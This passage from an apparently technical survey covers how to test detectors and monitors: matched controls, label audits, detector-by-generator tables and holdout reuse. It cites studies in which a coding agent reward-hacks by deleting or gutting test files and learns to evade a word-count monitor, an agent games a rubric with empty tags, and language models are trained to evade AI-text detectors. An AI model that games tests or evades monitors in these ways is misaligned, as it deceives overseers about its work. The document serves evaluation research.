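Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds had learned the intended concept. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the ordinary probe, because the test prompts for the probe trained on all four kinds came from the same collections as its training prompts, and all the casual test prompts came from one dialogue benchmark. The probe could have reached 100% by detecting that benchmark, without representing anything about evaluation.

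A matched control can also be a set on which a valid detector should perform no better than chance. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking by a coding agent, which means passing the tests without solving the problem, for example by deleting a test. One of their simplest detectors looked only at changes to the test file. On problems where the agent could not edit that file, it had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. An earlier variant, which they discarded, reached 0.883 on the same problems. It had an extra feature that was set only for attempts they had sent to a language model for labelling, so the feature revealed how they had selected the data.

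### Leaving out whole datasets

Matched controls work for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Leaving out whole datasets can reveal others. The tester trains the detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports tests of probes that detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. When the prompts were split at random, so that every dataset appeared in both training and test data, the AUROC was 0.998 and accuracy was above 99%. When one dataset at a time was held out, the AUROC of five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy to between 77% and 81%.

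One possible reason is that only seven of the datasets contained both malicious and harmless prompts. In the others, every prompt had the same label, so a probe could get the label right just by identifying the dataset. On the seven mixed datasets, the simplest probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 97.4% under the random split. Its threshold was reset for each dataset, so a badly placed threshold does not explain the difference.

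Shortcuts cause only part of the fall, because a dataset may contain a kind of attack that appears in none of the others, and a probe can miss it without having relied on anything irrelevant. The results also varied widely depending on which dataset was left out, so an average over 29 datasets is only a rough guide to the result on a thirtieth.

David and colleagues also made matched pairs by adding everyday typing mistakes, about three characters per prompt, that don't change the meaning. The simplest probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Someone looking only at AUROC would have missed most of the damage. Training the probe on prompts with similar mistakes raised the true positive rate to 93.8%.

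### Auditing the labels

If the labels are systematically wrong, a detector can learn the error and then score well against those labels. Jiang and colleagues show how this happens in 173,561 attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems.

An agent can try to cheat and fail, for example by deleting one test but still failing another. A developer who labels only successful cheating as cheating puts these failed attempts in the same class as honest work. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors on such labels and others on labels that also count failed attempts as cheating, then checked how well each detector ranked all cheating attempts above honest attempts at the same problem. Comparing attempts at the same problem is a matched control, because agents cheat more on some problems than on others.

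Where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on all cheating attempts reached AUROCs between 0.95 and 1.00, while those trained on successes alone scored between 0.13 and 0.65. Most of the latter fell below 0.5, so they tended to rate cheating as more honest than honest work. Nearly all the successful cheating in the training data came from problems with locked tests, which could have explained the result, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment using only problems with editable tests and equal numbers of cheating examples. One probe then scored 0.990 when trained with labels for all attempts and 0.177 with labels for successes alone.

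To find the cause, they split the attempts by whether the code had passed its visible tests. Among attempts that passed, the success-trained probe separated cheating from honest work well, with an AUROC of 0.930. Among those that failed, its AUROC was 0.158, meaning it mostly ranked honest work as more suspicious than cheating. A probe trained only to predict whether the code would pass also reversed the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.128 over all attempts. This suggests that the success-trained probe had partly learned to detect passing, but Jiang and colleagues conclude that this does not fully explain the result. When they removed failed cheating from the honest examples in training, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.648, still far below 0.990.

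Other detectors passed the same check. On problems with locked tests, most cheating attempts passed and most honest ones failed, so checking only whether the code passed gave an AUROC of 0.742. Among passing attempts alone, that information can't distinguish cheating from honest attempts, yet the detectors that read the model's activations still scored between 0.993 and 0.998.

The labels for all cheating attempts needed an audit too. To save work, Jiang and colleagues had first had GPT-5.4 judge only some attempts and counted the rest as honest. They later checked a random 1,000 of the unjudged attempts on the editable-test problems and found that 104 were cheating. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file without writing a solution, and a filter for very short answers had kept them from being judged. Judging the skipped groups in full added 8,413 cases of cheating to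 the data set. In the editable-test part of the test set, about a third of the cheating attempts had been labeled honest, so a detector that correctly flagged them would have been marked wrong.

Five of the 901 attempts sampled from those still unjudged after the correction were cheating. If that share holds for all 36,661 unjudged attempts, about 200 labels are still wrong, too few to matter much. An annotator who could not see GPT-5.4's labels also reviewed 305 attempts and agreed with 97% of the final labels. This is reassuring, but there was only one annotator, who used a language model to help read the code.

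### Which tests still work when the generator trains on the score

All these tests evaluate a detector on outputs that nobody has yet optimised against it. Once the detector's scores are used to train the generator, some of the tests remain valid and others need new data.

Comparing a detector's scores on genuine training items with its scores on unseen genuine items still works, because training the generator does not change the genuine items. But this comparison reveals only memorisation. A detector that flags every text under 100 words has memorised nothing and would pass the test, yet a generator could defeat it by writing longer texts.

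r_v can mislead if the detector is frozen. In the first row of the earlier table, the detector scored training images at 2.0, validation images at 1.9 and generated images at −1.0, so r_v was 0.03. If training raises the generated images' average score to 1.8, r_v becomes 0.1/0.2, or 0.50, although the detector is exactly the same as before. A tester who wants to know whether a frozen detector has memorised should look at the gap between training and validation scores itself.

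An independent critic remains useful if the tester trains it on the current generator's outputs and doesn't let its scores influence the developers' decisions. Gulrajani and colleagues distinguish between evaluating finished models and setting a benchmark that developers will aim for. They cite work in which training a generator directly on the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, produced noise-like images with extremely high scores. They also mention evidence that one type of GAN may have exploited the same measure by accident. Choosing among versions of a generator by their critic scores carries a milder risk of exploiting the critic.

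Testing a detector on datasets left out of its training measures its accuracy on unfamiliar items, but those items were not selected to evade it. After a generator is trained on the detector's scores, the detector's accuracy can therefore be lower than it was on the left-out datasets. Matched controls have the same limitation, and the tester has to rebuild them from the new generator's outputs to learn how the detector performs on those outputs. The old controls still show which features the detector relies on, and therefore how training might change the generator's outputs.

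Jiang and colleagues trained their coding agent with a penalty from a detector that counts words and word pairs. At the start of training, the detector's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions was 0.96. By step 240 it was 0.14, and the detector scored 339 of 344 cheating solutions below 0.5. Cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. A second detector, which read the agent's activations and was not used in this training, flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.

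The matched controls had shown signs of the weakness. On editable-test problems, the word-count detector's AUROC was 0.946 over all attempts but only 0.703 among those that passed. A detector using 22 features of the code and tests scored 0.969 among passing attempts, and the agent did not learn to evade it within 240 steps. A detector using just seven of those features scored 0.628, and more cheating got past it when it supplied the penalty. This pattern comes from three detectors and only 17 problems, so it may be a coincidence, but the comparison is easy to make before training starts.

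Auditing labels matters more during training, because a low detector score may mean only that the cheating is better hidden. In these experiments, GPT-5.4 rather than the detector used in the reward classified the agent's passing solutions as cheating or not.

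## Testing detectors across successive generators

Two of the detectors Jiang and colleagues tested disagreed about the same coding agent's cheating, so anyone who saw only one result would have misjudged how easy the cheating was to detect. Developers who train several generators in turn and fit a new detector to each have more results to keep separate, because each detector has a separate accuracy on each generator.

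### The detector-by-generator table

Suppose developers fit a detector, D0, to outputs of G0 and train G1 on its scores. They fit D1 to outputs of G1, train G2 on D1's scores, and finally fit D2 to outputs of G2. A tester then runs all three detectors on new outputs of all three generators, each time with an equal number of genuine items. The table gives invented balanced accuracies:

| | G0 | G1 | G2 |
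|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| D1 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| D2 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

A school that bought D0 and never updated it gets the accuracies in the first row. At a threshold that flags 5% of genuine items, D0 catches 95% of G0's outputs but only 15% of G1's and 25% of G2's.

Refitting the detector to each new generator still works, with accuracies of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 along the diagonal. Generators becoming nearly indistinguishable from people therefore does not explain D0's failure. D2's accuracy of 0.92 alone implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.84 between G2's outputs and genuine items.

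The entries below the diagonal show how newer detectors perform on older generators. D2 reaches only 0.62 on G0, where D0 reached 0.95. If the developers made each detector by training the previous one further, D2 has forgotten much of what D0 had learned. If they trained D2 from scratch, it never learned to recognise G0. In either case, a school that replaces D0 with D2 gets worse at detecting G0's output.

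The school could run all three detectors and investigate any text that at least one of them flags. But if each flags 5% of genuine texts, together they could flag up to 15%. The school could instead fit a single detector to outputs of all three generators and add a row for it to the table. That row would show how much accuracy the broader detector loses on each generator.

D0 does slightly better on G2 than on G1. The developers trained G2 on D1's scores, so training did not penalise features that only D0 detects, and those features could return. With 1,000 outputs from each generator, chance would rarely produce a difference this large, but with 50 it easily could.

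Zuo, Avraham and Drummond (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Forests for Better Conditioned Adversarial Learning*, published a table of this kind for four GANs. It gives each discriminator's log loss, which is lower when the discriminator gives the correct labels higher probabilities. The diagonal differs here because each discriminator trained alongside its own generator instead of being fitted to a finished one. On pictures of flowers, the discriminator of DCGAN, one of the four, had a loss of 3.47 on its own generator and 2.52 on one of the others. It did worst on its own generator for both flowers and faces, as one might expect if that generator had learned to fool it. The other three discriminators did not show this pattern.

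Zuo and colleagues calculated every loss partly on genuine images withheld from training, to penalise discriminators that had memorised their training images and flagged everything else. A discriminator that gave every image a probability of one half would have a loss of 1.39. Across flowers and faces, 30 of the 32 losses are higher, so most of the discriminators must have made confident mistakes. Readers can't tell from the losses whether moving the threshold would correct these mistakes, which is a reason to report accuracies or AUROCs as well.

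### When the diagonal falls

In a different invented table, the diagonal falls from 0.95 to 0.78 and then to 0.58. Even D2, the detector fitted to G2, does little better than chance. The generator may have improved, but D2 may also be a worse detector than D0.

To tell the two apart, the tester has to give every refit detector the same design, the same number of training items and the same effort in choosing settings. If D0 learned from 50,000 outputs and D2 from 500, the shortage of data could explain the fall in accuracy. The generators should also answer the same prompts at similar lengths. If G0's test outputs run to 500 words and G2's to 50, each output gives D2 less evidence. The genuine items should come from the same source throughout, since a change from essays to chat messages could make detection harder even if the generator stayed the same.

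A useful check is to repeat D2's entire fitting procedure on stored outputs of G0. The resulting detector should reach about 0.95. If it reaches only 0.65, something is wrong with the procedure, and the low result on G2 is weak evidence about G2.

If this check succeeds, the tester can try larger detectors and other designs, and should also make sure that G2 isn't repeating stored human texts. Even a sound result of 0.58 would not mean that G2 is a perfect imitation, because with 1,000 items of each kind, 0.58 is about seven standard deviations above chance.

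### Tournaments between saved models

*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) uses a tournament to summarise results that would be hard to read in a table of dozens of detectors and generators. In each match, one discriminator judges a batch of generated items and a batch of genuine ones, and every wrong verdict counts as a win for the generator. When the batches are equal in size, the generator's win rate in that match is 1 minus the discriminator's balanced accuracy. The generator's tournament win rate is its average win rate over all the discriminators.

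In the first invented table, the tournament win rate rises from 0.24 for G0 to 0.27 for G1 and 0.30 for G2, so the generators seem to improve steadily. Yet refit detectors recognise all three almost equally well. Without D0 in the tournament, the win rates would be 0.34 for G0, 0.18 for G1 and 0.25 for G2, and the oldest generator would come first. Win rates are therefore meaningful only within one tournament, as Olsson and colleagues stress. They used 20 to 60 discriminators, so leaving one out made little difference, but they warn that it could matter a great deal in a smaller tournament.

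Skill rating makes the result depend less on which generator is matched with which discriminator. Chess federations use it to estimate each player's strength from wins and losses, counting a win against a strong opponent for more. Olsson and colleagues used a system called Glicko2, which gives every generator and discriminator an estimated skill and an uncertainty. Each match includes genuine items, so a discriminator cannot earn a top rating by flagging everything.

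Their first tournament used 20 saved versions of one GAN trained on photographs of house numbers. The win rate and the skill rating both tracked the generator's progress about as well as a standard measure of image quality. When the researchers left out matches between versions from very different stages of training, the win rate stopped being informative, but the skill rating still showed the improvement.

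In a larger tournament, the researchers compared six models trained on the same photographs, using 20 checkpoints for each of five GANs and one for a model of another type. Only three of the GANs supplied discriminators, because the other two GANs' discriminators needed the label of the digit in each picture and the sixth model had no discriminator. The skill ratings placed genuine photographs first and put the models in a plausible order. They agreed with the Fréchet distance, a measure of image quality, except about the best GAN. The researchers preferred their own system's ranking there, but this is weak support because they were judging their own method by eye.

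Olsson and colleagues also trained a generator to imitate a Gaussian distribution with correlated variables, a toy problem it could solve almost perfectly. It had done so by iteration 8,000, and discriminators saved from then on were no longer useful for judging generators. Discriminators from a Chekhov GAN, which trains each side against several past versions of the other, could still judge earlier generators after that point, and skill ratings based on them matched the generator's true error better. This supports the earlier warning that the last discriminator of a successful run may be a poor detector.

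Tournament scores have other limits. Adding a model to a tournament of N models can take up to 2N new matches, and reproducing a rating requires the same set of players. The discriminators judge one item at a time, so they can miss a lack of variety in a generator's output. They also learn only which of two familiar sources an item resembles more, so their scores for unfamiliar items are hard to predict. When the researchers drew black rectangles on genuine photographs, photographs with a few small rectangles got a lower rating than completely covered ones.

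### The duality gap

A tournament includes only the opponents that somebody saved. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, ask instead how much either side could still gain by training a new model against the other. They write M for half of V, the quantity that a discriminator tries to raise and a generator tries to lower, and define

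duality gap = (highest M of any discriminator against the current generator) − (lowest M of any generator against the current discriminator)

The first term, which the paper calls the minimax loss, is the result of the best refit discriminator. The second is the result the current discriminator would get if developers froze it and trained the most damaging generator against it. The gap between the two terms is never negative, and it is zero only when neither the discriminator nor the generator can gain by changing alone.

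The same calculation works roughly for the first invented table, with balanced accuracy in place of M. For D2 and G2, the highest accuracy in G2's column is 0.92 and the lowest in D2's row is 0.62, a gap of 0.30. But nobody has yet trained a generator against D2. If a new generator, G3, lowered D2's accuracy to 0.55, the gap would grow to 0.37. Searching a limited list of opponents can understate the gap but not overstate it. Grnarova and colleagues make a similar point about the tournament of Olsson and colleagues, which they see as an approximate search for a generator's worst opponent.

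With networks of unlimited capacity, the duality gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between genuine and generated items. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions that never overlap. In the earlier example with four kinds of output, the divergence falls only from 0.19 for G0 to 0.17 for G1, although the frozen detector's balanced accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The minimax loss would show that G1 is barely closer to genuine output than G0 by this measure.

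To estimate the gap, Grnarova and colleagues split the data into three separate sets: one for training the GAN, one for finding the worst opponents and one for measuring the result. They find the opponents by training copies of the current discriminator and generator for a fixed number of steps. The method needs no labels or pretrained classifier, as Borji notes, so it also works for text and sound.

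On a standard set of small photographs, the duality gap ranked four GANs in the same order as two common measures of image quality. For a GAN trained without regularisation, however, the gap correlated at only 0.32 with FID, one of those measures, compared with 0.88 for the minimax loss. The researchers suspect that the generator was improving while its discriminator got worse. A tester who reports the gap's two terms separately can see whether the generator or the discriminator has changed.

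A small estimated gap is weak evidence that no better opponent exists. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) note that computing the exact gap is intractable and that the usual search can stall. The search starts from the current networks and follows the slope of M, so it stops wherever the slope is zero, even if better opponents are nearby. The estimate can then be close to zero for a GAN that has collapsed. They make small random changes to the starting parameters, which usually lets the search continue. Using saved models avoids the search, but the strongest opponent may not be among them.

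### Separating feedback from ordinary drift

G1's developers trained it on D0's scores, but they also trained it for longer than G0, perhaps on newer data or with other rewards. Any of these differences could have lowered D0's accuracy on G1. Detectors can lose accuracy even on new generators that weren't trained on their scores, which is why some image benchmarks order generators by release date.

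A no-feedback control measures this ordinary drift. Developers train a second generator, C1, from G0 with the same extra training as G1 but without the detector's reward. If D0 has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on G0, 0.85 on C1 and 0.55 on G1, then about 0.10 of the 0.40 fall is due to drift and 0.30 to the reward. Without C1, a reader would attribute the whole fall to the reward.

C1 should receive the same prompts, the same number of training steps and any other rewards that G1 received. If the detector's score was G1's only reward, removing it would leave C1 with no reward to learn from. Developers can instead shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt, so that C1 gets the same rewards overall but they don't indicate which answers the detector scored higher. They should also train several copies of C1 and G1, because two runs of the same procedure can produce different generators.

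*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to want such a control, although it is about graders of an AI agent's work, not detectors of generated text. The agent, a fixed language model, improved by writing itself reusable instructions, or skills, based on attempts that an automatic grader had marked as failed. On a database task, the grader was right only about half the time, yet the agent improved as much as it did with correct verdicts. The researchers explain that failed attempts came with error messages, which were useful even when the grader's verdict was wrong. Someone who saw only the improvement would have attributed it to the grader.

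### Held-out detectors, false positives and quality

D0's failure on G1 doesn't show whether other detectors would fail too. To find out, the tester trains a second detector, H0, on G0's outputs and keeps H0's scores out of the generator's training. Ideally, H0 has a different design from D0. If H0's accuracy falls only from 0.95 on G0 to 0.90 on G1, the generator has mostly learned to evade D0 in particular. If it falls to 0.60, G1 has lost features that both detectors relied on.

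Developers sometimes keep detectors apart in this way. For example, PeerReveal, a project on AI-written text, separates the detectors it uses for reward from those it releases. But keeping H0's scores out of the reward isn't enough if developers use those scores to choose which version of G1 to release.

The table also needs a fixed false positive rate. The tester sets each detector's threshold on one set of genuine items, keeps it for every generator in that detector's row, and measures the false positive rate on other genuine items. Otherwise, two very different detectors can look equally good. A detector that catches 55% of generated texts and flags 5% of genuine ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. So does one that catches 90% and flags 40%, but it is eight times as likely to flag an honest writer's text.

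A generator can also lower detection rates by producing outputs that nobody would want, so the tester should report quality alongside accuracy. In another task Zhang and colleagues studied, the agent wrote analysts' reports, and a rubric gave credit for tags that linked figures to evidence. New skills raised the rubric score by 0.26, partly because the agent wrote tags in place of figures. At the peak, about 30% of the tags had no figure beside them. A stronger language model not used in the training compared these reports with ones written before the training, and rated the earlier report higher in 88% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

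Adding a check for missing figures cut the share of empty tags to about 1%. The judge still preferred the new reports only 12.6% of the time, up from 12.2%, because it also penalized the tags themselves, which the task required. After the researchers explained the format to the judge, it preferred the repaired reports in 77% of decided pairs. A quality check can itself be wrong, so someone should read a sample of its reasons before trusting the result.

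### How repeated use wears out a test set

All these results lose value if developers keep using the same test items to improve their detectors. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a test result is a valid estimate of accuracy on new items if the detector is independent of the test items. When a developer changes a detector in response to its test score, the new detector depends on those items, even if the developer has never seen them.

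The effect can be large. Suppose a developer tests 500 detectors that guess at random on the same 1,000 items, reverses the answers of every detector that scores below 50%, and combines all 500 by majority vote. The combined detector will score about 71% on this test on average, but still only 50% on new items. It scores higher on the test because each detector's score provides a little information about the correct labels, and the vote combines that information across all 500.

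Choosing the best detector from a list fixed in advance does less harm than adaptive use, in which each result affects the next attempt. Statisticians can correct for the length of a fixed list. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries that a data set of n items can support grows exponentially with n if the answers never influence later queries, but only linearly if they do and nobody takes precautions.

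Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, in which a program stands between the developers and the test set, or holdout:

1. A developer submits a detector, and the program compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, the program replies only that they agree.
3. If they differ by more than a set amount, the program returns a figure with a little random noise added.

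A developer whose detector scores 0.93 in training and 0.92 on the holdout therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout items. If the holdout score is 0.81 instead, the developer learns that the detector has overfitted, but not exactly by how much. According to IBM Research (2015), validation should reveal nothing about the holdout to an analyst who has not overfitted. The number of queries the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows at most with the square of that size.

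A simpler precaution is to reply only "pass" or "fail". Dwork and colleagues show that if the answers total k bits, the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k. With 10,000 test items, the chance that a fixed detector's measured accuracy is wrong by more than three points is below one in 30 million. Ten pass-or-fail answers multiply that chance by at most 1,024, to about one in 32,000. Ten scores with three decimal places could take about 10^30 combinations of values, so the same calculation would give no useful limit on the chance of error.

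Researchers disagree about how much damage reuse does in practice. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* mentions the concern that held-out data in competitions leads to overfitting and the opposing view that it generally does not. It also suggests that data repositories record how often people have run tests on each dataset, which would at least let readers judge the risk.

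A reusable holdout's guarantee applies only when all items come from one fixed distribution, so testing detectors on a new generator requires a new locked set of that generator's outputs.

The developers may also learn what kinds of item a tester likes to use, even if the items are always new. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator who draws k tasks at random in each round and publishes them with the score. After t rounds, their upper bound on the resulting loss to society is proportional to

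kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks, ten rounds of 10 tasks bring this fraction to 0.09, and ten rounds of 100 tasks bring it to 0.50. Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier, since the variance is roughly proportional to 1/k. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must keep adding new kinds of task. For detector tests, that could mean new subjects, lengths and styles of text.

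### Anchors and locked sets

A program that revises the detector automatically may use the test data hundreds of times without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by strictly dividing the data. Their grader combines small checks, each for one kind of fault, and a search program keeps adding checks and trying new combinations. The search uses a ten-item anchor set (five clear failures and five good answers with trusted references) and a larger set of unlabelled outputs. They use a locked set of 40 to 48 tasks only to measure the results.

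The search favours combinations that agree with the anchor labels and with the majority of the checks on unlabelled outputs. It cannot select a combination that gives no usable verdict on the anchor set, or one that passes everything, fails everything or never reaches a verdict.

The researchers then removed these guards, along with a rule for undoing harmful changes to the agent's skills. On the report-writing task, all three runs of the search settled on a check that almost never found a fault. The resulting grader passed 94% to 100% of the attempts it judged, compared with 75% to 83% for graders developed with the guards, but the search still gave it a perfect score. The agent did as well on the locked set as one with a properly anchored grader, because practice alone improved its skills. The failure was visible in the share of attempts passed, but not in the grader's internal score or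 the agent's progress.

The evidence comes from only three runs on one task, but the difference was large and all three went the same way. Another version kept the guards but dropped the rules for admitting and retiring checks, and its grader did not collapse. This suggests the anchor mattered more to the grader's validity than careful management of its checks. Ten anchor items were enough here, but all the models came from the Claude family, and a generator under stronger pressure to fool the grader might find faults that no anchor item contains.

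The locked set was also not fully isolated, because the rule for undoing harmful skills used results from it. The main comparison uses each run's best round out of 100, and Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise in each round at about five points. If all 100 rounds were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 12 points above the true level. Zhang and colleagues report that their graders retained 88% to 110% of the improvement that agents achieved with correct verdicts or the best available rubric. Taking the best round inflates both improvements, which brings their ratio closer to 100%. The averages they report over the last ten rounds are a safer basis for comparison.

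## Evidence from detectors of AI-written text

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, published a table of each detector's results on each generator. They trained copies of Llama-2, an open language model from 2023, each on the scores of one detector, and then ran six frozen detectors on the text the copies wrote.

The detectors come in three pairs. The RoBERTa detectors are classifiers that OpenAI trained to recognise text by GPT-2. Log probability and log rank measure how predictable a language model finds each word. DetectGPT and DetectLLM rephrase a passage slightly and measure how much less predictable it becomes. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the original Llama-2 and on the six trained generators:

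| Generator | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log probability | Log rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Trained on RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Trained on RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Trained on log probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
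| Trained on log rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Trained on DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Trained on DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

### Blind spots and transfer

Every detector did worse on the generator trained on its own score. RoBERTa-large's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63 on the generator trained on its score, while DetectGPT's stayed at 0.81 on the same generator. On the generator trained on log probability, the AUROC of log probability fell from 0.69 to 0.32, while RoBERTa-large's was 0.86. This 0.86 is also a rough no-feedback control for RoBERTa-large, since it suggests that further training alone would not have lowered its AUROC.

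In every row, at least one detector still has an AUROC of 0.83 or more, about as high as the best detector's on the original model. Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of 0.83 implies a total variation distance (TV) from human text of at least 0.42, and the original 0.84 implies at least 0.43. Nothing in the table suggests that any of the generators came much closer to human writing. Their text instead changed in ways that some detectors miss. The score of 0.32 is also evidence of a remaining difference, because it is well below chance.

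Training a generator against one detector tended to make similar detectors perform worse too. Training on RoBERTa-large lowered RoBERTa-base's performance from 0.78 to 0.55, and training on DetectGPT lowered DetectLLM's from 0.82 to 0.54. Shared design does not explain all of this transfer, because training on log rank lowered the performance of both RoBERTa detectors more than training on RoBERTa-large did. Transfer can also be one-way. Training on RoBERTa-large lowered log probability's performance from 0.69 to 0.61, but training on log probability did not lower RoBERTa-large's.

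This makes the choice of held-out detector important. A tester who held out RoBERTa-base when evaluating the generator trained on RoBERTa-large might have concluded that machine text had become hard to detect in general, but would have seen no change with DetectGPT held out instead.

Nicks and colleagues suggest that detectors which are hard to train against use features that any accurate detector would need, so learning to evade them also helps against other detectors. For example, the generator trained against the log-probability detector evaded it easily but left the median AUROC of all six detectors at 0.74. The generator trained against RoBERTa-large evaded that detector less well but lowered the median to 0.65. DetectGPT does not fit this pattern, and six detectors are too few to establish it.

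The trained generators remained usable. RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 0.62 on one of them, and GPT-4 judged that generator more fluent than the original model in 52.1% of comparisons, though a human evaluation slightly favored the original. For a version that lowered the AUROC to 0.28, GPT-4 judged the trained generator more fluent in only 41.1% of comparisons, so the strongest evasion reduced quality.

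### Commercial detectors and low false positive rates

Training a generator on RoBERTa-large's scores also lowered the AUROC of Originality.ai, a commercial detector whose scores were not used in that training, from 0.99 to 0.69. Training on Originality.ai's own scores lowered it to 0.62. Originality.ai uses a model similar to RoBERTa-large, so keeping a detector private may provide little protection if a public detector relies on the same features.

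The other commercial results are less clear. Winston AI fell from 0.53 to 0.20, but it was already close to chance before training. Sapling barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. For GPTZero, one table gives 0.57 both before and after training, while another gives 0.16 for what appears to be the same generator.

In a test modelled on classroom creative writing, training the generator reduced Originality.ai's detection rate much more than its AUROC. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85 after one round of training and to 0.71 after a second. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of generated texts it caught fell from 89% to 32% and then to 23%. A school that saw only the AUROC after the first round might have kept using a detector that missed about two-thirds of generated texts.

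A frozen detector also lost accuracy on longer texts. On essays by a chat version of Llama-2, RoBERTa-large's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.26 after Llama-2 was trained on essays. Training Llama-2 on general instructions instead lowered the AUROC to 0.43.

### The advice against relying on text detectors

Nicks and colleagues advise against continuing to use text detectors. They argue that people can train against any new detector, and that robust detection may be unsolvable in practice.

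Their results support the first part of the argument, that a low score is poor evidence that a person wrote the text if people can obtain scores from that detector or a similar one. The tables do not establish that the problem is unsolvable, because all the detectors in them are frozen and every generator in the six-detector comparison was still easy for at least one of the other detectors to recognise.

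A teacher does not know which detector a given essay might evade. Running several detectors would help, but it would also lead to more false accusations. According to the paper, Vanderbilt University switched its detector off because of a false positive rate of only 1%.

However, many people use ordinary chatbots that no one has trained to evade detection. For their texts, how well the detector works on new models matters more than the results on trained generators. The advice is most persuasive for misconduct cases, where the writer has a motive to evade detection and a mistake can do serious harm. It is weaker for low-stakes uses such as initial spam filtering.

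### Using the loop to improve a detector

Developers can also find a detector's weaknesses by training a generator to evade it, and then train the detector on the generator's output. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) did this in *RADAR* with a detector and a paraphraser, a model that rewrites machine-written text. They rewarded the paraphraser according to the detector's estimate of the probability that a person had written the paraphrase, and trained the detector on human text, the original machine text and the paraphrases.

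These AUROCs are averages over eight language models and four collections of human text:

| Detector | Original machine text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR lost some accuracy on the original text but did much better than the other detectors on paraphrases. Neither paraphraser had trained against the finished detector. In each training round, RADAR's own paraphraser changed first and the detector then adapted to it, and Hu and colleagues kept the pair from the round in which the detector did best. GPT-3.5-Turbo had never received RADAR's scores. A paraphraser that continued training against the finished detector might have lowered the 0.922 considerably.

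*RADAR*'s language models are now old, so the paper is mainly of historical interest. *Benchmarking AI Text Detection* (2025) tested its detector alongside others on newer models and evasion methods, and found "considerable unreliability".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, did let opponents respond to a finished detector. Their detector, GREATER, trains alongside an adversary that changes words in machine-written text. They measured the attack success rate, roughly the share of altered machine texts that get past the detector:

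| Type of alteration | Ordinary detector | GREATER |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 that ignore the detector's verdicts | 33.75% | 1.78% |
| Average of 5 existing attacks that adapt to the detector | 60.12% | 5.68% |
| GREATER's own adversary | 96.58% | 46.08% |

The most important result for GREATER is that its own adversary succeeded almost half the time, although the detector had trained against it. The overall average attack success rate of 5.53% obscures this. If the developers had tested only the five existing attacks, they would have thought that an adaptive opponent succeeds about 6% of the time.

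GREATER is still an improvement, since the same adversary got nearly everything past the ordinary detector and did better against every other defence it faced than against GREATER. Training against a stronger adversary also seems to help. As the developers strengthened the adversary, the success rate of ordinary paraphrasing fell from 10.80% to 3.45%. However, all these attacks alter texts, and none trains the model that writes them. GREATER could be more or less accurate on text from a generator trained against the finished detector.

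The paper's headline lead of 0.67 percentage points over the next best defence, OUTFOX, compares averages over different attacks. OUTFOX was tested only on the 11 alterations in the first row, where it let 6.20% of attacks through and GREATER let through 1.78%. Among defences tested on every attack, the runner-up let 15.67% through. Attack success rates cover only machine-written text, so readers also need the false positive rate.

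### A released detector that never supplied a reward

Li, Duarte and Li (2026), in *PeerReveal*, kept the detector they released separate from the detectors that trained their generators. PeerReveal sorts reviews of scientific papers into three classes: written by a person, generated by AI, and rewritten by AI from a person's review. Its developers proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a base detector on 36,152 ordinary reviews from machine learning, *Nature Communications* and the journal PeerJ.
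2. For each of the three fields, they trained a small generator on the combined scores of four frozen detectors.
3. They collected 8,464 difficult examples, made up of the generators' reviews and AI rewrites of human reviews.
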